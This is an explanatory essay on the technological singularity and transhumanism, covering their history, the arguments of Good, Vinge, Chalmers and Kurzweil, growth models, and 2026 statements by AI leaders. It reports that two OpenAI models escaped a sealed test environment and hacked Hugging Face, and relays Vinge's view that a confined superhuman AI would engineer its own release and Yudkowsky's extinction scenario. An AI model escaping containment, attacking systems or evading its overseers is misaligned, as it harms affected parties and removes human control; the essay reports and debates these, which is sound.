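# The singularity, transhumanism and the critique of technological salvation in Silicon Valley

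## What the singularity, transhumanism and technological salvation mean, and where the ideas came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven progress is too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. Singularitarians believe this point is likely and near, and most of them want to help bring it about safely. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. The two groups overlap, especially in and around Silicon Valley, and some critics treat their views as a single outlook. The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker calls it the ideology of technological salvation.

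The word "singularity" came back into the news in July 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an interview that the podcaster Ti Morse (2026) published on 25 July as "How to Start a Startup". He added that he had been waiting for this his whole life. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, wrote much the same on X.

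It is unclear exactly what Altman was claiming. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) had already written that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 he told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Within eighteen months, then, he had placed the world beyond the threshold, inside it and just short of it. People speak loosely on podcasts, and their exact wording shouldn't be held against them. Still, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a point when he complained, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that none of the executives making such claims has "actually defined what they mean".

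Some people hear a scientific claim in sentences like Altman's. They can point to decades of growth in computing power, an argument about feedback whose premises can be examined, and machines that now do original research. Others hear faith, because the speaker says he has waited all his life for an event that will transform the world for the better, in words that earlier enthusiasts used about destiny and the end of death. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of tech "prophets" who present a God-like machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Both reactions are reasonable because the word "singularity" has several meanings, some far easier to test than others.

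### Three senses of "singularity"

Writers disagree about where the metaphor comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, traces it to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. In this sense, the metaphor emphasises the speed of change. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to black holes, where density becomes infinite and an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon. Here the emphasis is on not knowing what comes after.

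The mathematical analogy also fits less well than it seems to. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, so that dx/dt = kx, its growth is exponential. It doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite, and no date on the curve is special. If growth accelerates faster, as in dx/dt = kx², the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at a definite time T. Only this second curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, assumes exponential growth, so his date of 2045 cannot be a mathematical singularity. He chose a threshold, a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines, and expects people to reach it by then.

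Yudkowsky (2007), a self-taught AI theorist in the movement, offered the most useful classification of the singularity's meanings. He separated three schools of thought and identified a mild and a strong claim in each.

The first is accelerating change. Technology helps to make more technology, so change speeds up, and anyone who expects the next thirty years to bring as much change as the last thirty will underestimate it. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including human-level AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

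An intelligence explosion, by contrast, would be a feedback loop. Human brains have produced all technology so far, but if technology can produce better minds, those minds can produce better technology for improving minds. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. In the strong version of the claim, it works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is only 0.9, the improvements add up to ten times the first one and then peter out, whereas at 1.1 they keep growing until they reach some physical limit.

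Yudkowsky credits the remaining school to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Its central claim is that people cannot predict what minds smarter than theirs will do, just as nobody can say exactly where a chess computer will move without playing chess as well as it does. In the strong version, the future after such minds appear is wholly unpredictable.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three mild claims support one another, while the strong ones contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what lies beyond the horizon, which the strong horizon claim rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its present pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Popular accounts often mix the three anyway. Eden, surveying the literature nine years later, found that every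 careful account combined acceleration, a break and superhuman intelligence, but a person can accept some of these without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the acceleration and the superhuman intelligence but denies the break, because he thinks this step need not matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity.

Whether Altman's sentence is true depends on which sense he meant. If he meant accelerating change, he was probably right, but people were also "in" the singularity in 1990, and arguably in 1850, so "now" adds little. If he meant an intelligence explosion, his claim was premature. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), published in August, noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, although parts of the self-improvement loop were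 taking shape. In December, Altman himself described pushing "the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as something still to come, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. If he meant a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted, his own statements conflict. He told the same interviewers that he could make no confident prediction about 2029, but also that they should expect nanobots, space elevators and the end of the common cold.

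Some of Altman's critics applied another test. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), wanted to see AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) also concluded that Altman was wrong. Other lab heads chose more careful words. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", a phrase that commits him only to acceleration.

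### AGI, superintelligence and the other terms

Most arguments for a singularity involve two stages of machine ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The definition of AGI varies more from writer to writer than that of superintelligence, which is fairly stable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) use AGI to mean a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they acknowledge that they have nothing very precise in mind. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 requires more, an AI that can do everything any human being can.

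The physicist Richard Jones thinks the standard for AGI has fallen. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of Becker's book on his blog, Soft Machines, he recalls that ten years ago people on every side of the debate would have expected a genuine AGI to have agency and some kind of consciousness. The working definition Becker found in Silicon Valley requires only a machine that can reproduce any economically productive human activity. Jones calls this definition vague and much weaker. It is easier to check than consciousness, but a company could meet it, announce that it had built AGI, and leave the public to imagine a conscious machine with agency.

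Transhumanism differs from these ideas because it is mainly a claim about what people ought to do. *Transhumanist values* (Bostrom, 2005) presents it as the view that humans should use technology to improve and lengthen their lives and to overcome human limitations. A transhumanist can think that AGI is centuries away, and someone who expects the singularity can dread it, as Vinge did. The two ideas overlap in a version of the singularity in which humans themselves become superhumanly intelligent. Eden distinguishes this from the version in which machines surpass us, and observes that writers usually describe the first as a utopia and the second as a danger to human existence. He argues that journalists who confuse the two versions have made the whole debate look sillier than it is.

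Technological salvation is a critics' term that hardly anyone would apply to their own beliefs. Becker uses it for the belief that technology can solve every problem, that growth must never end, and that people can transcend their physical limits. In Jones's summary, the second element is instead the expectation that the solutions will be immensely profitable. Jones shares Becker's view that this is an ideology, but the word needs care because critics may call a set of beliefs an ideology for different reasons. The evidence for the beliefs may be poor, they may serve somebody's interests, or people may have come to hold them for bad reasons, such as a fear of death. These are separate charges, and a belief that enriches a billionaire or comes from a fear of death may still be true.

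### From the Russian cosmists to the Singularity Summits

The choice of where to begin a history of transhumanism already favors one view of it. The standard short account, *A history of transhumanist thought* (Bostrom, 2005), starts with prehistoric burials and the ancient human wish to get around every limit, which makes transhumanism look like the latest form of something everybody has always wanted. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association seven years earlier. Jones, a critic, traces transhumanism back to a small group of Russian thinkers with one very peculiar project.

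The founder of that group, the cosmists, was Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian. He taught that humanity had a "common task", owed to its ancestors, of using science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Because the earth could not hold them all, people would have to settle other worlds. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who as a teenager read in the library where Fedorov worked, later derived the basic equation of rocket flight and argued that humanity should spread through space. The idea that death is an engineering problem was thus linked to space settlement well before the computer.

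The idea of runaway machines has separate roots. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), an ecologist's critique, begins its chronology in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper, observed that machines were evolving far faster than living things. He warned that people might end up as the machines' domestic animals. Fisher and Severini recount how the American historian Henry Adams later took the rate at which coal output doubled, turned it into a general "Law of Acceleration" and extended it to human thought. He calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" in or before 2025, the year Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*.

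In the 1920s, British scientists added biology to these ideas. J. B. S. Haldane, in his 1923 lecture *Daedalus*, predicted that people would take control of their own heredity and that most children would one day develop outside the womb. He also expected people to see each biological invention as a perversion at first. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He imagined large inhabited globes in space, and brains that outlived their bodies inside machines and eventually joined together. His book anticipated a good part of the later transhumanist programme, without God or resurrection.

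The name came from a biologist too. In his essay "Transhumanism", Julian Huxley (1957) wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole if it wished, and that this new belief needed a name. He wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley, who was also a prominent eugenicist, was thinking of education and social reform at least as much as of machines. He had already used the word in a 1951 lecture, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall had used it in 1940. Dante had coined an Italian verb, *trasumanar*, for what happens to a soul as it rises into heaven.

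The word "singularity" appeared a year after Huxley's essay, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The account rests on Ulam's memory alone and does not mention intelligent machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion".

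The next four figures each proposed a specific technology. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) for cryonics, in which people are frozen at death in the hope that later doctors can repair them. This gave believers something they could do immediately. In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill drew up plans for huge rotating colonies in space, built with materials from the moon. K. Eric Drexler, who began his career in O'Neill's circle, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. If they worked, these machines could also repair Ettinger's frozen bodies from within. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Mind Children* (1988) how a robot surgeon might copy a brain piece by piece into a computer,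 a process called mind uploading. Mind uploading also came to depend on nanotechnology, because Kurzweil and others later counted on tiny robots to read the state of the brain. A plan that depends on another unproven plan is weaker than either looks alone, which is one reason nanotechnology comes up so often in the disputes.

These were mostly separate enthusiasms until the late 1980s, when the Extropians made them into a movement. Max More and Tom Bell, two young philosophers in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later an institute, and an e-mail list brought together people interested in cryonics, nanotechnology, AI and free markets. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More also gave "transhumanism" roughly its present meaning in a 1990 essay. The Extropians had a milder idea of the singularity. Their FAQ defined it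 as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky later objected that they gave no argument for this definition.

Vinge tied the word "singularity" to the arrival of minds greater than ours, and people have mostly used it that way since. In 1983 he published what Fisher and Severini call the first statement that the singularity was inevitable, and argued that people could be more certain that it would happen than of how. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he named three forces behind it: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since no one would want to be second to build a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, while Eden credits von Neumann, who used it first as far as anyone can tell.

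Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to make transhumanism more academic and politically broader than it had been under the Extropians. In 2000 Yudkowsky and his backers set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. Its main goal, by Pueyo's account, was to develop a "friendly AI" with a mind equal or superior to a human's. The institute introduced a new worry to the movement, that AI might arrive as predicted but have the wrong goals.

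Kurzweil popularised these ideas with *The Singularity Is Near*, his 2005 bestseller, which combined exponential curves, nanotechnology, longer lives and the merger with machines into a single forecast with dates. Jones encountered the movement that same year, when its members invited him to San Francisco to argue that nanotechnology should look more like biology. Drexler was there, as was Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing. Jones was struck by the rest of the audience, which included bloggers, dot-com millionaires, senior people from the defence industry and the occasional congressman.

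In 2006 Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference hosted by Yudkowsky's institute. Two years later Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University to bring such technologies into business sooner, with Google, Cisco and Nokia among its corporate founders. In 2012 the university bought the Summit and the institute's name, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then the word "singularity" was falling out of favor. Fisher and Severini write that researchers who disliked Kurzweil's talk of destiny stopped using his vocabulary, but doubt that those researchers gave up the assumptions behind it.

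Much of the debate now comes from three younger movements. The rationalist community grew up around blogs such as *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong*, where Yudkowsky and others wrote about how to reason better and about the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them are longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the far future matter most because so many people could live then. Effective accelerationists, who appeared online in 2022, want AI and economic growth to go as fast as possible and regard most talk of danger as an obstacle. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group most of these movements with older ones under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.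 People dispute whether they form a single family, since some of the supposed members want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up.

### Where the sides part

Fisher and Severini point out that the first question about AGI is whether it will transform society at all, which public debate tends to skip in favour of whether it would save people or kill them. They call people who expect such a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, like Vinge and Kurzweil, hold that it is inevitable. Weak ones, like Bostrom, hold that it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The sceptics are a looser group, united mostly by their disbelief in such a transformation.

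According to Fisher and Severini, believers in the singularity and sceptics disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period forecasts make sense, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. Knowing how today's AI works does not settle these disagreements. Sceptics see each technology improve steeply and then level off, and they expect the same of AI. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps climbing. This part of the dispute is about history, so evidence can bear on it, including evidence that has emerged since Fisher and Severini wrote.

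The transhumanist hopes also raise questions. Can medicine defeat ageing? Would a copy of a person's brain be that person? Can growth go on forever if people move into space? Critics also ask whether the outlook is a religion and whether that would count against it, how much of Huxley's eugenics survives in it, who gains from it, and whether its promises draw money and attention away from people alive now.

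Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and people who agree on one often disagree on another. Jones agrees with Becker about Mars, immortality and the politics of the very rich, but thinks Becker is too dismissive about AI.

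## The case that a singularity is coming

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than any of the companies now trying to start one, and its classic version is only a few sentences long. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
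2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

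Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 doesn't quite follow from step 3, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to improve much on itself. Good believed the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he expected the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

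Good's argument starts from the assumption that a superhuman machine already exists. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways a superhuman mind might arise, and having several made him more confident that one would. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that the users count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain.

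All of these except the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Mostly from that trend, Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for the past thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He suspected that using computers to enhance people's abilities would be much easier than building a mind from scratch. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

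Vinge argued from evolution that the change would be sudden. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be an equally large step. Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons did so much computing that the hardware of 1992 fell short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, people would have some very powerful computers but none that woke up, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

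### The premise that carries the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to set the argument out so that an opponent could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

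1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision by people or machines to stop. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

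Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, as far as biologists can tell, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him leave aside whether the machine would be conscious.

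The second premise depends on people building the first AI with a method they can extend. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Emulating a brain has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning looks more promising because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

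The third premise is Good's step 4, where Chalmers identified the argument's "most crucial assumption". He named it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain makes possible a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Read loosely, Good's step 4 is true in both cases, since each machine designs a better one, but only the first produces an intelligence explosion.

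Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the best way to resist the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. But he replied that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also showed that the argument for a singularity doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the other abilities we care about. If AI systems can write systems that are better programmers than they are, programming ability will grow explosively and the linked abilities will grow too. How much they would grow is an open question. Chalmers found the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the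 ability to be happy.

### Three growth curves

None of this shows how fast the process would go. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on a general theory of technological change, the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases this theory on two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next. In the second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into improving it, so the rate of growth increases.

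His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He also claimed, more loosely, that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. One can reproduce the figure by counting ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, ten at eight times and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460.

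Kurzweil gave the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the power of computers and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting for V gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). He then let the resources N that people spend on computing grow exponentially as well, with N = c₃e^(c₄t), and made the growth of knowledge proportional to both:

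dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Here the doubling time keeps shrinking, but W is finite on every date. Kurzweil accepts this, and wrote in 2001 that, mathematically, the singularity involves "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth will look infinite only to people who can't keep up with it.

The squared equation, which does reach infinity, would apply if a mind twice as intelligent made proportional improvements at twice the rate. Rearranging dI/dt = kI² as dI/I² = k dt and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = kt, so:

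I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kI₀), so k and I₀ determine the date of the singularity. The table shows all three kinds of growth, each starting from a value of 1 and an initial growth rate of 5% a year. In the double exponential, resources also grow by 7% a year, and in the equation with I², k is 0.05.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | dI/dt = kI² |
|---|---|---|---|
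| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 8.9 | infinite |
| 30 | 4.5 | 167 | no value |

After ten years, the double exponential is slightly ahead of the curve that becomes infinite ten years later. The two are hard to tell apart using only the first decade's data, which is one reason people can agree about the recent past of computing and disagree wildly about what comes next.

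A curve that takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky made a similar calculation in 1996, assuming that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021 but later abandoned the estimate. Chalmers calls this kind of acceleration a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine could think faster without thinking any better. If each generation of machines were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years.

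Neither Kurzweil nor Chalmers expects an actual infinity. Kurzweil noticed that if knowledge, W, grows according to an equation of the form dW/dt = Wᵃ, with a greater than 1, it becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because his data fitted a double exponential. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them. Steep growth could still leave people far behind before it hit a physical limit.

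Economists have a version of the condition that is easier to connect with data. They write the growth rate g of technology, A, roughly as:

g = θR^λ/A^β

Here θ is a constant and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, since doubling the number of researchers tends to produce less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. While people do the research, their number limits R. But if AI does the research, and better technology yields more and better AI researchers so that R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

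So growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, meaning the returns to research exceed the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 19%, and the equation predicts infinite technology at a definite date. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Technology still improves without limit, so superintelligence could arrive eventually, but there would be no explosion. The calculation also assumes that AI can supply everything research needs. If research also needs scarce chips or slow experiments, R won't keep up with A and growth will be slower.

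### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's dates begin with an estimate of the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he reckons that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what the brain's regions do. He then fits a double exponential to the twentieth-century computers. According to that fit, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y is 10 to the power of:

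6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of one human brain, in about 2023. By 2037 the same computing power would cost one cent. In about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he equates with ten billion human brains, or the whole human race.

Human-level AI also needs software, and Kurzweil expects much of it to come from reverse-engineering the brain. That helps to explain why he puts human-level AI at 2029, some years after the hardware becomes cheap. His 2045 date for the singularity is based on the quantity of computing, with a billionfold gain as the threshold. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing in 2005, which would buy a billion human races' worth of computing at $1,000 each. The formula alone reaches that threshold in 2049, but he also expects spending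 to rise, which would bring the date forward.

Computing power grows so steeply that even a very large error in estimating how much computing a brain does would change the forecast date little. This weakens the common objection that nobody knows the true figure. Kurzweil's own estimate for simulating every neuron and connection in detail is 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Using that in the formula instead of 10¹⁶, a thousandfold increase, delays the $1,000 computer that matches the brain by less than nine years.

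His dates are much easier to dispute on software than on hardware. Chalmers, who broadly accepted the argument, thought software was the bigger bottleneck and considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He wrote in 2010 that people still had to find the right algorithms and that no one had come close.

### How AI leaders make the case now

Fifteen years later, Altman argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that the hardest discoveries were behind us and that the insights behind systems like GPT-4 would take AI very far. He said researchers were already using AI to do AI research faster, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people were still running the process. If they could do ten years of research in a year or a month, the rate of progress would change.

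Altman also described economic and physical feedback loops. AI earns money, which pays for more computing infrastructure. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data centre construction became automated, the price of intelligence would fall towards the price of electricity. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026, and these have arrived. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

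He calls this singularity gentle because he expects people to get used to each wonder and then take it for granted. Exponential growth "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, but it is one smooth curve. He agrees with Kurzweil on the mathematics, even though he borrows the image of an event horizon from those who expect a sudden break.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a more detailed case that AI research is about to speed up. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but they had since solved a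 Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours.

Sceptics reply that AI is good at proving things but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. On this view, persistent trial and error by machines is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. It's a good argument, though testing a new training method at full size can take a lot of computing, usually far more than checking a proof.

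Altman was more worried in his interview of December 2026 than in his essay. He expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power and some kind of feedback from data, to invent things that nobody could have invented before. The nanobots and space elevators were his most extreme examples, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, also quotes him on video games and new chips. He thought the order of these inventions was unpredictable but the trend was certain. Sanders reports that Altman also expected AI to lower prices so much that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better.

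But Altman also wanted a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict the future well. This would mean stopping short of a singularity in Vinge's sense. Altman, who called himself a natural accelerationist, said he had come to this conclusion with regret. He didn't think the limit had to be permanent, because people would get smarter too. It's less clear who would set it. Sanders describes this as a job for governments, whereas Stanciuc describes a common limit that the AI companies would agree among themselves.

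Altman also criticised his own industry. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said AI companies had in effect been offering people material wealth in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future. He compared this to asking people to be happy pets, and thought it was both the wrong goal and bad publicity.

### Hopeful and fearful believers

The risk of catastrophe was part of the idea from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. By 1965 he was also writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

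Kurzweil, the leading optimist, argued in his 2001 essay that superhuman minds would grow out of human civilisation and remain part of it, because people would merge with them. Anyone who chose not to merge would see these minds as "transcendent servants", able to satisfy people's wishes with a trivial part of their power. He still thinks of machines as part of us, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes giving a machine language and purpose as a way of "expanding who we are". Altman, too, said in July that he expected a hugely positive result, but his call for a limit suggests that he no longer thinks a good outcome will happen by default.

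Vinge thought a superhuman machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was possible. He didn't believe anyone could keep it locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build the less restricted version. He also thought that, because of competition, no government could prevent the singularity, though people might still influence how it began.

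Yudkowsky once looked forward to the singularity and is now the best-known of the believers who fear it. In *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, Collier recalls that he founded his institute to build a superintelligence. He now accepts the intelligence explosion and adds two claims. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI the values they intend, and that rapid self-improvement would distort those values further. The second is that whatever goals the resulting machine had, keeping people alive would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to achieve them. The machine could kill people without hating them, because they would be in its way, and since the first failure would kill everybody, there would be no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want development to stop, and would make it illegal to own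 more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Collier worries about superintelligence too, but she thinks the book hardly defends its most important premise, that AI will jump suddenly from below human level to far above it. If AI improves gradually, even if quickly, researchers can study systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump, but Collier seems right that his certainty depends on one. Without a jump, there is still a case for taking the danger seriously, but the claim that people will get only one try is much harder to defend.

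Many fearful believers hold less extreme views. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He wants a pause in improving the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until work catches up on security and alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

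Some of the remaining disagreement is about dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan. They differed more over how AIs would treat people they greatly outnumber and outthink, and over how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

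## The case for going beyond human limits

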